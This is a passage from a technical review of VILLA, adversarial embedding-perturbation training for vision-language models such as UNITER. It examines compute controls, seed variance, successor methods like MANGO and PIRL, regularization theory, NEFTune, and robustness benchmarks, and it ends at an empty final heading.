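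UNITER and VILLA take the same number of pretraining steps, which answers the first point as the reviewer put it. UNITER's released code also uses a batch size of 5,120, so the discrepancy seems to be between UNITER's paper and its code. It would hardly favour VILLA anyway, because batch size here counts words and image regions, and VILLA's 6,000 steps of 5,120 come to 31 million of them, against 51 million for 5,000 steps of 10,240. The area chair who recommended the paper by Gan and colleagues considered the reviewers' concerns settled.

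But VILLA-base still used about twice UNITER-base's pretraining computation, and at least three controls could show whether the perturbations earned the difference:

- UNITER-base could train for 400,000 ordinary steps.
- It could keep its 200,000 steps but process three times as many image-text pairs in each of the last 100,000. This would test whether three perturbed copies of a pair are worth more than three different pairs.
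- It could run VILLA's full procedure with random perturbations of the same length in place of computed ones, as Miyato and colleagues did for text.

Gan and colleagues report none of these. The omission probably matters less for fine-tuning, because their training curves show VILLA's lead over UNITER growing as fine-tuning proceeds, so UNITER seems unlikely to catch up with more steps. It remains unclear whether more steps would close the gap in pretraining, where adversarial training brought a smaller gain and used more compute.

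#### How much is luck?

Training the same model twice gives different scores because the data order and some of the initial weights are random. Gan and colleagues report a single score for each setting, without error bars or the number of runs.

Some of the variation may be visible in Gan and colleagues' own tables. The base model with adversarial fine-tuning scores 59.08 on VCR in one table and 59.30 in another. The large model's VQA score is given as both 74.48 and 74.32, so its gain from adversarial fine-tuning is either 0.66 or 0.50. Gan and colleagues label the baseline a reimplementation, but eight of its eleven scores match UNITER's published ones to the second decimal, which fresh runs would hardly do, so most of it is probably the published result. They are unlikely to have neglected the baseline, since five of VILLA's six authors had also written UNITER. In one test they did retrain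 both models, using only VQA's training set, and VILLA still led by 71.27 to 70.35.

A proper measurement of the variation comes from another paper, *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020). Researchers fine-tuned five models of this generation, including UNITER-base, ten times each on NLVR2 and RefCOCO+, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation averaged 0.3 points, and a model's best and worst runs often differed by a point or more. They then repeated the pretraining ten times per model, which could also change the score on several tasks by more than a point.

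If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.4, and a gap below about 0.8 may be chance. VILLA's gains on NLVR2 (1.45 and 1.49 points) are larger than that. Its gains on VQA and SNLI-VE are close to 0.8 or below it, although VQA's much larger test set may make scores there steadier. *Learning More May Not Be Better* (2022) reports that ten seeds on Flickr30k image retrieval gave scores up to 2.44 points apart, with a standard deviation of 0.87, the widest spread of any task in the study. VILLA's gains on the same test were 2.22 points for the base model and 0.70 for the large model, both smaller than that 2.44-point spread.

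The results are more convincing together than individually. Adversarial fine-tuning came out ahead on all six tasks with UNITER-base and all three with LXMERT. If it had no effect, it would have an even chance of coming out ahead in each comparison, and a 1 in 512 chance of doing so in all nine.

This calculation assumes that both methods had the same number of attempts, which may not be true. Gan and colleagues chose the step length and the weight of the KL term separately for each task, typically from two step lengths and three weights. Even if these settings have no effect, the best of six runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points will be almost 0.4 points above the mean on average. Some of that advantage could carry over to the test data. The improvement is very likely real, but it may be a few tenths of a point smaller than reported, which would be a large part of the gain on VQA.

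Differences between models of this period have shrunk before when the comparison was better controlled. UNITER-base's published VQA score was 2.15 points higher than that of ViLBERT, an earlier two-stream model. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* found a lead of 0.1 points when both models used the same pretraining data and settings. VILLA's comparison with UNITER is much better controlled than the comparison of published scores, because the data and architecture already match, but nobody seems to have repeated it with several seeds and equal computation.

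### Did later models adopt it?

Few researchers went on to use adversarial training to improve accuracy. In their 2022 survey of vision-language pretraining, Nguyen and colleagues list adversarial training as one of six directions in the field, but the method they describe is VILLA. They also present VILLA as a way to defend models against attacks, a subject that Gan and colleagues had left to future work.

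*Dense Contrastive Visual-Linguistic Pretraining* (Shi, Shuang and colleagues, 2021) introduces the closest successor, DCVLP, which builds on UNITER and LXMERT. Both models learn partly by predicting the features or object class of hidden image regions, using targets from an object detector whose labels are often wrong or too coarse. DCVLP replaces this task with a contrastive one. Two copies of the network process differently perturbed versions of the same image and text, and training pulls together the two output vectors for the same region and pushes apart those for different regions.

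Contrastive learning on images usually makes its pairs by rotating or cropping photos, which is impossible when the model receives stored region features. In DCVLP, Shi and colleagues instead make the pairs by masking words and regions or by adding PGD perturbations to the embeddings. They report significant improvements over LXMERT and UNITER, especially when the final task's images look unlike those used in pretraining. Because DCVLP also changes the pretraining task, its lead over UNITER can't be credited to the perturbations alone.

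Other papers use the technique to defend models against attacks. *HateProof* (2023) applies VILLA to hateful-meme detectors, mainly to make them harder to fool, and *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) uses adversarial token embeddings to train models to refuse harmful requests.

A likely reason the practice did not spread is that it triples the computation per step, which is tolerable for a model with 86 million parameters but burdensome for one with several billion. Gan and colleagues named faster adversarial training as the next thing to work on. Models without a frozen detector also lack the stored region features that made image perturbations convenient.

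The idea returned in August 2026 in a different kind of training. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two multimodal language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model writes an answer and a program checks it against the known solution. Models trained this way tend to lose accuracy when someone rephrases the instructions, and Tang and colleagues wanted to prevent that.

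The PIRL method has the same two components as VILLA. A few projected gradient steps find a small perturbation that lowers the model's expected reward, and a KL term penalizes the model if its word-by-word predictions change under that perturbation. But the perturbation changes only the token embeddings of the instruction, such as the request to put the answer in a box, and leaves the image and question alone. PIRL also trains on five wordings of the instruction and uses a reward that distinguishes a wrong answer from a badly formatted one.

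On ordinary prompts, PIRL averaged 52.8 percent over seven benchmarks with the older model, against 52.2 for GRPO, the standard algorithm for this kind of training. With the newer model, the averages were 58.4 and 57.5. The adversary accounts for hardly any of this gain. Tang and colleagues also trained the older model three times with the full method and three times with only the adversary removed. On three exam-style benchmarks, it scored 44.5 with the adversary and 44.4 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.4. They say the adversary does no detectable harm, and do not claim that it raises accuracy by itself.

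## Why would worst-case noise on embeddings improve accuracy?

Training on worst-case perturbations is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the embeddings. This penalty discourages overfitting, and VILLA's training curves are consistent with that explanation. The noise may not have to be worst-case, however, since random noise combined with a KL term has worked about as well as an adversarial search in language models.

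### A penalty on sensitivity

Let $x$ stand for all the input vectors of one example, region features and token embeddings together. For a short perturbation $\delta$, the loss is nearly linear:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)\cdot\delta$$

Among all perturbations of length at most $\epsilon$, the one that raises this most has length $\epsilon$ and points along the gradient. The product is then $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length, so

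$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla L(x)\|$$

Adversarial training minimises the average of the right-hand side, so it has to reduce both the loss and the size of the gradient. A smaller gradient makes the loss less sensitive to the features. The approximation error grows with $\epsilon^2$.

Suppose a logistic classifier has two features with weights $(3, 4)$. Its margin $m$ is the weighted sum of the features, with the sign flipped if the correct label is negative, and its loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. An example with margin 1 has a loss of 0.313. The weight vector has length 5, so a perturbation of length 0.1 can lower the margin by at most 0.5, which raises the loss to 0.474. The gradient at the original example has length $5/(1+e) \approx 1.345$, which gives a first-order estimate of 0.448 for the perturbed loss. This is a little low because the loss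 curves upwards.

A classifier can lower the penalty without reducing its margin by spreading its weight over several features. If two features both equal 1 for a positive example, weights of $(5, 0)$ and $(2.5, 2.5)$ produce the same margin, but the second weight vector has length about 3.5 instead of 5. The second is also safer on new data, where one of the two features may be wrong.

#### Random noise is much weaker

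A random perturbation of length $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions typically has a component of only $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ along the gradient, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. In UNITER-base, the embeddings of the six tokens in "What is the dog holding?" (counting the question mark) contain 4,608 numbers, so random noise typically changes the loss about 1/68 as much as worst-case noise of the same length.

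Averaged over many draws, even this small linear effect cancels, and what remains depends on curvature. *PRISM* (2026) derives the result for Gaussian noise on token embeddings:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+n)\big] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each coordinate, and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each coordinate. In the two-feature example, random noise of length 0.1 raises the average loss only from 0.313 to 0.326.

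In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) credit Bishop with the old result that adding noise to the inputs acts as a smoothness penalty. They object that random noise smooths a network equally in all directions, although the network is usually far more sensitive in some directions than in others.

#### How large is the penalty in VILLA?

VILLA trains on perturbations that have moved zero, one and two steps up the gradient, so to first order its average penalty is one step length times $\|\nabla L\|$. On VQA the step length is only 0.001, so unless the gradients are very large, the penalty is unlikely to explain a gain of more than half a point. The random start may supply much of the useful noise, but its size depends on the radius, which is unreported.

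#### A case with an exact answer

For kernel regression no approximation is necessary. This method maps each input to a fixed feature vector, which may have infinitely many dimensions, and predicts a number with a linear function $f$ of that vector. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, perturb the feature vector by up to $\delta$ (here a radius) and prove that the worst squared error is

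$$\big(|y - f(x)| + \delta\,\|f\|\big)^2$$

Ridge regression, the standard regularised method, minimises $(y-f(x))^2 + \lambda\|f\|^2$. Adversarial training also penalises the size of $f$, but its perturbation radius is easier to choose in practice than $\lambda$. A radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples works well whatever the noise level in the data, whereas a good $\lambda$ depends on that level.

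On Abalone, a dataset of shellfish measurements, the adversarial version with this default radius explained 57 percent of the variance in clean test data, the same as ridge regression with a cross-validated $\lambda$. With a fixed radius of 0.1, the adversarial version explained only 38 percent. So in the setting that theory covers best, feature-space adversarial training matched a well-tuned regularizer, but did worse when the radius was too large.

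Classification is already harder to analyse. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) derive an approximate form of adversarial training for kernel classifiers that is convex only when there are two classes. The theory applies even less directly to a transformer, because it learns its features during training.

### What the KL term adds

The gradient penalty depends on the correct label, but VILLA's KL term does not. For a small perturbation, the symmetric KL divergence between the outputs with and without it is approximately

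$$L_{kl} \approx \delta^{\top} F\, \delta$$

where the matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how quickly the output probabilities change in each direction. Its worst case is $\epsilon^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $F$. For the logistic classifier above, this formula gives 0.049, and the exact value is 0.054.

The adversarial loss and the KL term give the most weight to different examples. In the logistic classifier, the gradient of the loss is largest for examples that the model gets badly wrong. The KL term is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, so it peaks at $p = 0.5$. A mislabelled training example that the model confidently assigns to the other class therefore adds a lot to the adversarial loss but very little to the KL term.

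Miyato, Maeda and colleagues justify virtual adversarial training with the general belief that similar inputs should have similar outputs. They illustrate it with a small two-dimensional dataset. Early in training, the classifier assigns different labels to points in the same cluster. The penalty is very high along the boundary that cuts through the cluster, so training pushes hardest for smoothness there.

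This helps to explain why the KL term could improve VILLA, but not the size of the improvement. The term grows with the square of the perturbation, so it should be tiny for the two short steps that VILLA takes on VQA. Yet adding the KL term and the clean loss raised FreeLB's gain from 0.12 points to 0.59.

### Signs of less overfitting

The most direct evidence comes from Gan and colleagues, who plotted LXMERT's accuracy during fine-tuning on VQA and GQA, with and without adversarial training. On both datasets, the adversarially trained model had lower training accuracy and higher validation accuracy, as one would expect of a regularizer. The lower training accuracy is informative only if it holds on clean examples, since perturbed ones are harder by design, but the higher validation accuracy is informative either way.

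UNITER's curves on VQA show a similar pattern, with ordinary training ahead at first and VILLA overtaking it after a few hundred steps. Gan and colleagues also fine-tuned intermediate versions of the model from pretraining on VQA, using ordinary training. The adversarially pretrained model pulled ahead once the adversarial steps began, and its lead grew from there.

#### Attention probes

Gan and colleagues also examined attention in the pretrained models. A transformer layer has several attention heads, each of which computes how much every vector draws on every other. UNITER-base has 144 heads in total. For phrases that human annotators had linked to a region of a photo, Gan and colleagues recorded each head's highest attention weight between the region and any word of the phrase. They used the largest of these weights to find the head that best identifies the link. They ran a similar analysis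 on pairs of regions joined by a relation such as "holding".

The average weight over five kinds of phrase and five relations was 0.223 for VILLA and 0.195 for UNITER. VILLA's weights were higher in all ten categories. The weight for "holding" was 0.241 in VILLA and 0.200 in UNITER, and the weight for vehicles was 0.202 in VILLA and 0.194 in UNITER.

These numbers show that adversarial pretraining changed the attention on pairs that belong together, but not that the model identifies such pairs more reliably, because the averages cover only true pairs. A model with sharper attention everywhere would also score higher, and only a comparison with unrelated pairs could rule this out. A high attention weight also doesn't mean that later layers use the information. Finally, the probes were run on pretrained models, while most of VILLA's accuracy gain came from adversarial fine-tuning.

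### Does the noise have to be adversarial?

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, removed the search. Their method, R3F, adds random noise $z$ to the token embeddings and penalises any change in the output:

$$L(x) + \lambda\, L_{kl}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+z)\big)$$

R3F's objective is VILLA's without the adversarial loss and with random noise in the KL term. By the R3F paper's count, an R3F update takes as much compute as four forward passes, compared with three for ordinary fine-tuning and at least six for FreeLB.

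R3F clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large on GLUE. Aghajanyan and colleagues report that it matches or exceeds FreeLB, though "matches" is fairer. On CoLA, the grammar task, they compare R3F's best score from ten runs, 71.2, with FreeLB's published median from five runs, 71.1. R3F's median was 70.6, so a method with no adversary still came within about half a point of FreeLB on a task where both gained around three points over ordinary fine-tuning.

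"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" attributes the gain to reducing representational collapse, in which fine-tuning destroys general knowledge that the model acquired in pretraining. The paper tests this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on film reviews, freezing it, and training a single linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. R3F or a close variant gave the best features on every task, and ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst. SMART, an adversarial method with a KL term much like VILLA's, came in between. Reduced collapse may well explain the gain from VILLA's adversarial fine-tuning, but it can't explain the smaller gain from adversarial pretraining, where there is no earlier knowledge to protect from a new task.

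#### NEFTune

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known use of random embedding noise, fine-tuned language models to follow instructions and added uniform random noise to the token embeddings at every step, without a KL term and without searching for the worst-case noise. For a text of $L$ tokens with $d$ numbers each, it scaled the noise by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$, giving it a total length of about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$. With $\alpha = 5$ this is 2.9, several times the length of FreeLB's perturbations on most tasks, although embedding scales may differ between models.

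Noise greatly improved results on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. LLaMA-2-7B won 29.79 percent of comparisons when fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset without noise and 64.69 percent when fine-tuned with it. The average win rate across four training datasets rose from 57.7 to 72.8 percent.

The noisy models also wrote much longer answers, which GPT-4 tends to prefer. Jain and colleagues tested whether length explained the gain by making the ordinary LLaMA-1 model write more:

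| LLaMA-1-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.36 | 375 |
| Asked for long and comprehensive answers | 48.01 | 621 |
| Prevented from stopping before 250 tokens | 38.58 | 1,111 |
| NEFTune | 61.99 | 1,058 |

Answer length explains at most part of the gain. Jain and colleagues' evidence for regularization is better than VILLA's in one respect, because they measured loss without noise on both the training data and a different instruction dataset. NEFTune raised the training loss and slightly lowered the loss on the other dataset. Models trained with it also copied less of the training answers' wording when responding to training prompts.

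However, NEFTune did not improve accuracy. Scores on four standard multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, stayed about the same. The size of the gain in answer quality depends on the judge. When GPT-4 compared the noisy and ordinary models, the noisy model won 92.8 percent of the time. When the researchers compared 140 answer pairs blind, it won 74.6 percent of those that were not ties.

Jain and colleagues also compared NEFTune with FreeLB. On a set of more complex instructions, with ChatGPT as the judge, LLaMA-1 scored 62.30 without noise, 63.48 with FreeLB and 67.45 with NEFTune. FreeLB's adversarial search therefore did not improve chat quality over NEFTune's random noise. Jain and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation of why NEFTune works.

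#### Attempts to repeat it

The *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Chinese language model, includes an independent test of NEFTune. Human evaluators preferred the model trained with noise 55 percent of the time when training data were limited, and 48 percent of the time with the full dataset of 4 million samples. This drop is expected of a regularizer, since a larger dataset is harder to overfit, but even 55 percent is a much weaker result than the original ones.

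*SymNoise* (2023) reports an even higher AlpacaEval score than NEFTune, 69.04 percent, by using noise in opposite directions. Measures other than judged answer quality mostly show little change. *Retro-li* (2024) added NEFTune's noise to a language model that looks up related passages, and its predictions of Wikipedia text did not improve when averaged over random seeds. In *Fighting Randomness with Randomness* (2024), noise on BERT's inputs lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 points across seven classification datasets. NEFTune is still used for small datasets, as in *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026), which trains on fewer than 1,700 annotated sentences.

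Plain random noise thus seems to do little for accuracy on classification tasks. Adding a KL term, as in R3F, or an adversarial search, as in FreeLB, raises it. VILLA uses both, but Gan and colleagues did not test the KL term with random noise. Li and colleagues later compared Gaussian with adversarial noise in MANGO.

### Larger batches or more varied data?

The larger virtual batch may add to the gain, but it isn't necessary and probably isn't the main cause. FreeLB and VILLA both use one, yet FreeLB didn't help UNITER on VQA as much as VILLA did. R3F doesn't use one, yet it didn't fall behind FreeLB. Zhu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa with ordinary PGD, which has no virtual batch, and still improved on standard fine-tuning on two of three tasks, from 86.7 to 87.4 on RTE and from 69.9 to 70.8 on CoLA.

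The perturbed copies of each example may also work like data augmentation, which adds altered examples that keep their labels. Zhu and colleagues cite a theorem by which a learning method that is invariant to $T$ transformations may have a generalization error up to $\sqrt{T}$ times smaller. They suggest that FreeLB benefits because it trains on perturbations of several sizes. But the theorem gives only the largest possible advantage, which is a factor of about 1.7 with three perturbations. Variety alone is probably not enough, because plain random noise also produces a new copy of every example at each step, yet its results on BERT were flat.

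### Flatter minima

Many researchers believe that a network generalizes better if its loss stays low when its weights change a little, in other words if training ends in a flat minimum. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method from 2020, looks for such minima directly:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|e\|\le\rho}\; L(\theta + e)$$

This is adversarial training with the perturbation $e$ on the weights instead of the inputs. To first order, it adds $\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta L\|$ to the loss.

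For token embeddings, FreeLB is close to SAM applied to the lookup table alone, except that every sentence gets its own perturbation. The table is part of the model's weights, so adding $\delta$ to the embedding of "holding" has the same effect on the dog question as adding $\delta$ to that word's row in the table. The correspondence is looser for region features, which are not weights. A change to the first layer that processes them could have the same effect as a perturbation for any single photo, but it would also affect all the other photos.

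Theory supports a link between noise and flatness, mostly for noise on weights. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reviews results showing that Gaussian noise on the weights penalises curvature. *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (2025) derives a bound on generalization error that depends on curvature, but it assumes strong convexity, which deep networks do not satisfy. For inputs, *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) cites earlier evidence that flatness is associated with robustness to noise on the tokens entering a transformer's inner layers. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) proves an upper bound on the loss from small perturbations in terms of smoothness and flatness. This bound implies that a flat, smooth model can withstand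 perturbations, but not that training on perturbations makes a model flat.

Gan and colleagues report no measurement of flatness. The closest is from Zhu and colleagues, who searched around each test sentence for the perturbation that raised the loss most. The median increase was smallest for FreeLB on all three tasks; on CoLA it was 0.00014, compared with 0.00061 for ordinary fine-tuning. So FreeLB training makes the loss flatter around new inputs.

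A smaller increase did not always come with higher accuracy. On MRPC, the paraphrase task, FreeLB reduced the median increase by almost two thirds, but the model scored 91.17, below the ordinary model's 91.67. On CoLA, the model trained with PGD had an increase 21 times as large as the ordinary model's and still scored about a point higher. The link is weak on these two tasks, although Zhu and colleagues describe the measurements as consistent with accuracy.

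### Perturbations that stay near real data

Adversarial training on pixels usually lowers clean accuracy, so an explanation of VILLA's gain should also account for this difference. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) offer a possible reason in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Realistic images fill only a thin, curved region of pixel space, called the data manifold. They found that ordinary adversarial examples leave this manifold almost at a right angle, so training on them teaches a model about images that occur only in attacks.

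They then searched for adversarial examples on the manifold. They knew the manifold exactly for a synthetic set of letters, because a program produced each image from a font and settings such as rotation and scale. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained generative networks to approximate it. They perturbed the short code that the generator turns into an image, and kept changes that made the classifier fail without changing the true class. The results looked like plausible new images, such as an "8" without its tail. These failures are errors on realistic data, and training on them improved ordinary test accuracy.

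VILLA could benefit in the same way if small moves in region-feature space correspond to realistic changes in a photo, but nothing in its search ensures that they do. Stutz and colleagues searched a generator's latent space, where every point yields an image of roughly the right kind, whereas VILLA follows the gradient in any direction through a space of 2,048 dimensions per region.

Words provide a clearer test, because almost any small perturbation of a token embedding lands between the entries of the lookup table, where no text can produce it. Jain and colleagues checked 5,200 training examples for NEFTune and found that, at the noise levels they used, every noisy embedding remained closest to its original token, so the noise never turned one word into another. In VILLA, perturbing words helped UNITER-base on VQA as much as perturbing image regions did. It should have helped less if staying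 near real data were essential.

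## Does it help with reworded questions, edited images and questions written to fool the model?

VILLA beats UNITER on most hard test sets, but usually by about the same margin as on ordinary ones. Both models lose nearly the same number of points when questions are reworded. Questions that people wrote to fool a model remain very hard for VILLA. An outside team fine-tuned VILLA and found that it did not consistently beat UNITER even on ordinary questions.

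### Reworded questions

VQA-Rephrasings contains 40,000 questions from VQA's validation set, each with three human rewordings. Gan and colleagues used it as a "proxy for robustness evaluation" in place of real attacks. For this test, UNITER-base and VILLA-base were trained without the validation set. BUTD and BAN, in the first two rows, are older models without vision-language pretraining.

| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Drop |
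|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 61.51 | 51.22 | 10.29 |
| BAN | 64.97 | 55.87 | 9.10 |
| UNITER | 70.35 | 64.56 | 5.79 |
| VILLA | 71.27 | 65.35 | 5.92 |

Adversarial training raised the model's score by 0.79 points on reworded questions and 0.92 points on the originals, so there is no sign that it made the model less sensitive to wording. The drop in score from original to reworded questions grew slightly, but too little to count as harm. UNITER's drop is little more than half of BUTD's, which Li and colleagues credit to the varied text in UNITER's pretraining data.

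This is roughly what VILLA's settings would suggest. "What does the dog have in its mouth?" has more tokens than its paraphrase "What is the dog holding?", and most of the words are different and in a different order. VILLA's steps on VQA are very short, so they are unlikely to move a sentence near its paraphrase.

VILLA does better on a second measure, a consensus score that Li and colleagues computed over the four wordings of each question. It counts a group of wordings as correct only if the model answers all of them correctly. With groups of one, VILLA-base raised the score from 71.29 to 72.18. With groups of four, it raised the score from 56.31 to 57.93, a gain 1.8 times as large. Better models tend to gain more on the stricter score, but for the move from UNITER-base to UNITER-large, the gain with groups of four was only 1.4 times the gain with groups of one. So VILLA probably makes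 answers a little more consistent than its higher accuracy alone would.

The more direct approach is to train on altered questions and images themselves. *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering* (2020) adds paraphrases that fool the model and images altered by a gradient-based attack to the training data. It reports better accuracy on clean examples and more resistance to attacks.

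### MANGO: a network that learns to make noise

Li and colleagues wanted a method that would help on many kinds of hard question at once. MANGO, short for Multimodal Adversarial Noise GeneratOr, replaces VILLA's gradient search with a small neural network $g_\phi$. The network takes a vector $a$ of Gaussian noise and turns it into a perturbation, which MANGO scales to length 1 and adds to the region features or token embeddings. For images, the objective is

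$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{L}_{std}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathcal{R}_{at}(\theta,\phi)\,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{at}$ now combines VILLA's adversarial loss and its KL term. The generator learns to raise the loss and the model learns to lower it.

MANGO updates the generator only once for every 20 or 40 updates of the model, which speeds up training. A step takes 1.44 seconds, compared with 1.92 for VILLA. Because the generator has only a few layers, it tends to keep producing one kind of noise, so every 400 or 800 steps MANGO discards it and trains a new one against the current model.

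MANGO's generator does not take the image or the question as input. It learns one distribution of noise that is effective against the model across examples, whereas VILLA computes a new perturbation for each example. For a given example and radius, an exact worst-case search would always find a perturbation at least as damaging as MANGO's noise.

MANGO also masks inputs at random, setting some region features to zero and inserting mask tokens into the question. Li and colleagues added masking because noise does not change basic statistics such as question length. Training questions in VQA average 6 words, but those in one of the test sets they used average 15.

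### Nine hard test sets

Li and colleagues compared the base models on nine test sets of four types: rewording, reasoning, edited images and shifted answers. For the two sets of edited images, lower numbers are better.

| Test set | What makes it hard | UNITER | VILLA | MANGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Rephrasings | Reworded questions | 64.56 | 65.35 | 65.80 |
| VQA-LOL Compose | Yes/no questions joined by "and", "or" or "not" | 54.54 | 54.90 | 56.22 |
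| VQA-LOL Supplement | The same, with extra questions made from captions and object labels | 50.00 | 56.17 | 56.49 |
| VQA-Introspect | A reasoning question and a simpler sub-question, both of which must be right | 56.80 | 58.29 | 58.33 |
| GQA | Questions with several steps of reasoning | 59.99 | 60.26 | 60.65 |
| IV-VQA | An irrelevant object erased from the photo (percent of answers that change) | 8.47 | 7.07 | 7.32 |
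| CV-VQA | One of the counted objects erased (percent of answers that do not fit the edit) | 40.67 | 38.28 | 38.11 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Common answers differ between training and test | 46.93 | 46.39 | 47.52 |
| GQA-OOD | Rare answers | 53.43 | 54.11 | 55.15 |
| Average | | 40.98 | 42.37 | 42.80 |

The average also includes ordinary VQA, and it counts the two percentages for edited images as negative scores. VILLA raises the average by 1.39 points, but almost half of that comes from VQA-LOL Supplement, where UNITER's score of 50.00 is no better than chance. On the other eight hard sets, VILLA gains an average of 0.86 points, almost the same as the 0.89 it gains on ordinary VQA.

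The large models show a similar pattern, with averages of 43.37 for UNITER, 44.33 for VILLA and 45.27 for MANGO. VILLA-large's biggest gain, 4.4 points on VQA-Introspect, should be treated with some caution because UNITER-large's training run may have gone badly. UNITER-large scored lower than UNITER-base on the main reasoning questions there (72.99 against 73.33).

#### Edited images

IV-VQA erases an irrelevant object from each image, which should leave the answer unchanged. VILLA-base changes its answer less often than UNITER-base, but it loses about as much accuracy from the edits. With UNITER, 3.89 percent of answers went from right to wrong after the edit and 2.60 percent went from wrong to right, a net loss of 1.29 points. With VILLA, the figures were 3.48 and 2.16, a net loss of 1.32. VILLA's overall accuracy on the set was also slightly lower, at 82.87 percent against 83.35 for UNITER.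 A penalty on sensitivity would have this effect because it makes all answers steadier, including the wrong ones.

Counting questions are harder. When the edit removes one of the counted objects, the model's answer should drop by one. VILLA-base did somewhat better at this than UNITER-base, but VILLA-large did worse than UNITER-large, with 37.55 percent of answers failing to fit the edit, compared with 36.66 percent.

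#### Shifted answers

VQA-CP v2 is the only test set on which VILLA lowered the score at both model sizes, from 46.93 to 46.39 for the base model and from 50.98 to 49.10 for the large one. It regroups VQA's questions so that the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. In an example from Li and colleagues, "white" is three times as common as "blue" in the training data. A model can do well in training by favouring "white" for questions about colour, and then fail on the test.

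Li and colleagues suspect that VILLA's small "local" perturbations regularize too weakly to prevent this. A simpler explanation may be that a tiny shift in a question's embeddings doesn't change its type, such as whether it asks about colour. The shortcut would then work just as well on perturbed examples as on clean ones, so adversarial training wouldn't discourage it. Training data designed to counter the bias helps far more. MUTANT, which adds many such image-question pairs, scores 69.52.

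Results are better on GQA-OOD, which also tests rare answers. VILLA-base gained 1.41 points on questions with rare answers and 0.23 on those with common ones, which would be expected if the method improves robustness to distribution shift. But the set has only about 3,000 questions, so the overall gain of 0.68 points represents about 20 more correct answers.

### How much is due to the noise?

MANGO combines noise with masking, and Li and colleagues tested them separately on five of the sets, using UNITER-base:

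| Added during fine-tuning | Rephrasings | LOL Compose | LOL Supplement | IV-VQA (lower is better) | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.56 | 54.54 | 50.00 | 8.47 | 47.29 |
| Gaussian noise on images | 65.17 | 54.46 | 50.68 | 8.45 | 47.29 |
| Adversarial noise on images | 65.42 | 54.59 | 52.54 | 7.52 | 47.38 |
| Adversarial noise and masking on images | 65.51 | 56.67 | 55.20 | 7.39 | 47.51 |
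| Gaussian noise on text | 64.73 | 53.66 | 54.59 | 8.46 | 46.59 |
| Adversarial noise on text | 65.36 | 54.12 | 52.95 | 7.99 | 47.09 |
| Adversarial noise and masking on text | 65.63 | 55.79 | 56.54 | 7.53 | 47.45 |
| Full MANGO | 65.80 | 56.22 | 56.49 | 7.32 | 47.52 |

Adversarial noise was better than Gaussian noise in nine of the ten comparisons, although Li and colleagues describe it as better in all of them. The exception is noise on text in VQA-LOL Supplement, where Gaussian noise scored 54.59 and adversarial noise 52.95.

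The comparison is also confounded by differences in noise size and training. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, so on a token embedding with 768 numbers its typical length is about 14, compared with 1 for the adversarial noise. Li and colleagues applied the Gaussian noise to only half of the training examples and without a KL term. Removing that term from the full MANGO method lowered its score on reworded questions from 65.80 to 65.01, slightly below plain Gaussian noise on images. The results on reworded questions therefore leave open whether the noise has to be adversarial, as did the results from language models. The case for adversarial noise is stronger on IV-VQA, where Gaussian noise had no effect and adversarial noise on images cut the changed answers by about a tenth.

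Masking accounts for the whole gain on VQA-LOL Compose, where adversarial noise alone made almost no difference. Li and colleagues attribute this to question length, since the extra mask tokens make training questions as long as the test questions. Length can't fully explain the gain, because masking image regions helped there even more than masking text. Li and colleagues report no run that uses masking without noise, so masking alone might do nearly as well as MANGO on these questions.

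MANGO's lead over VILLA is small and may be partly due to tuning. Li and colleagues set the masking rates separately for each test set, with the text rate ranging from 0.15 to 0.6. Five of the nine sets have only one evaluation split, so they may have chosen these rates using the same data they report results on. On VQA-CP v2, MANGO's gain over UNITER is 0.59 points against the baseline in the first table but only 0.23 against the baseline in the ablation.

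### Questions written to fool a model

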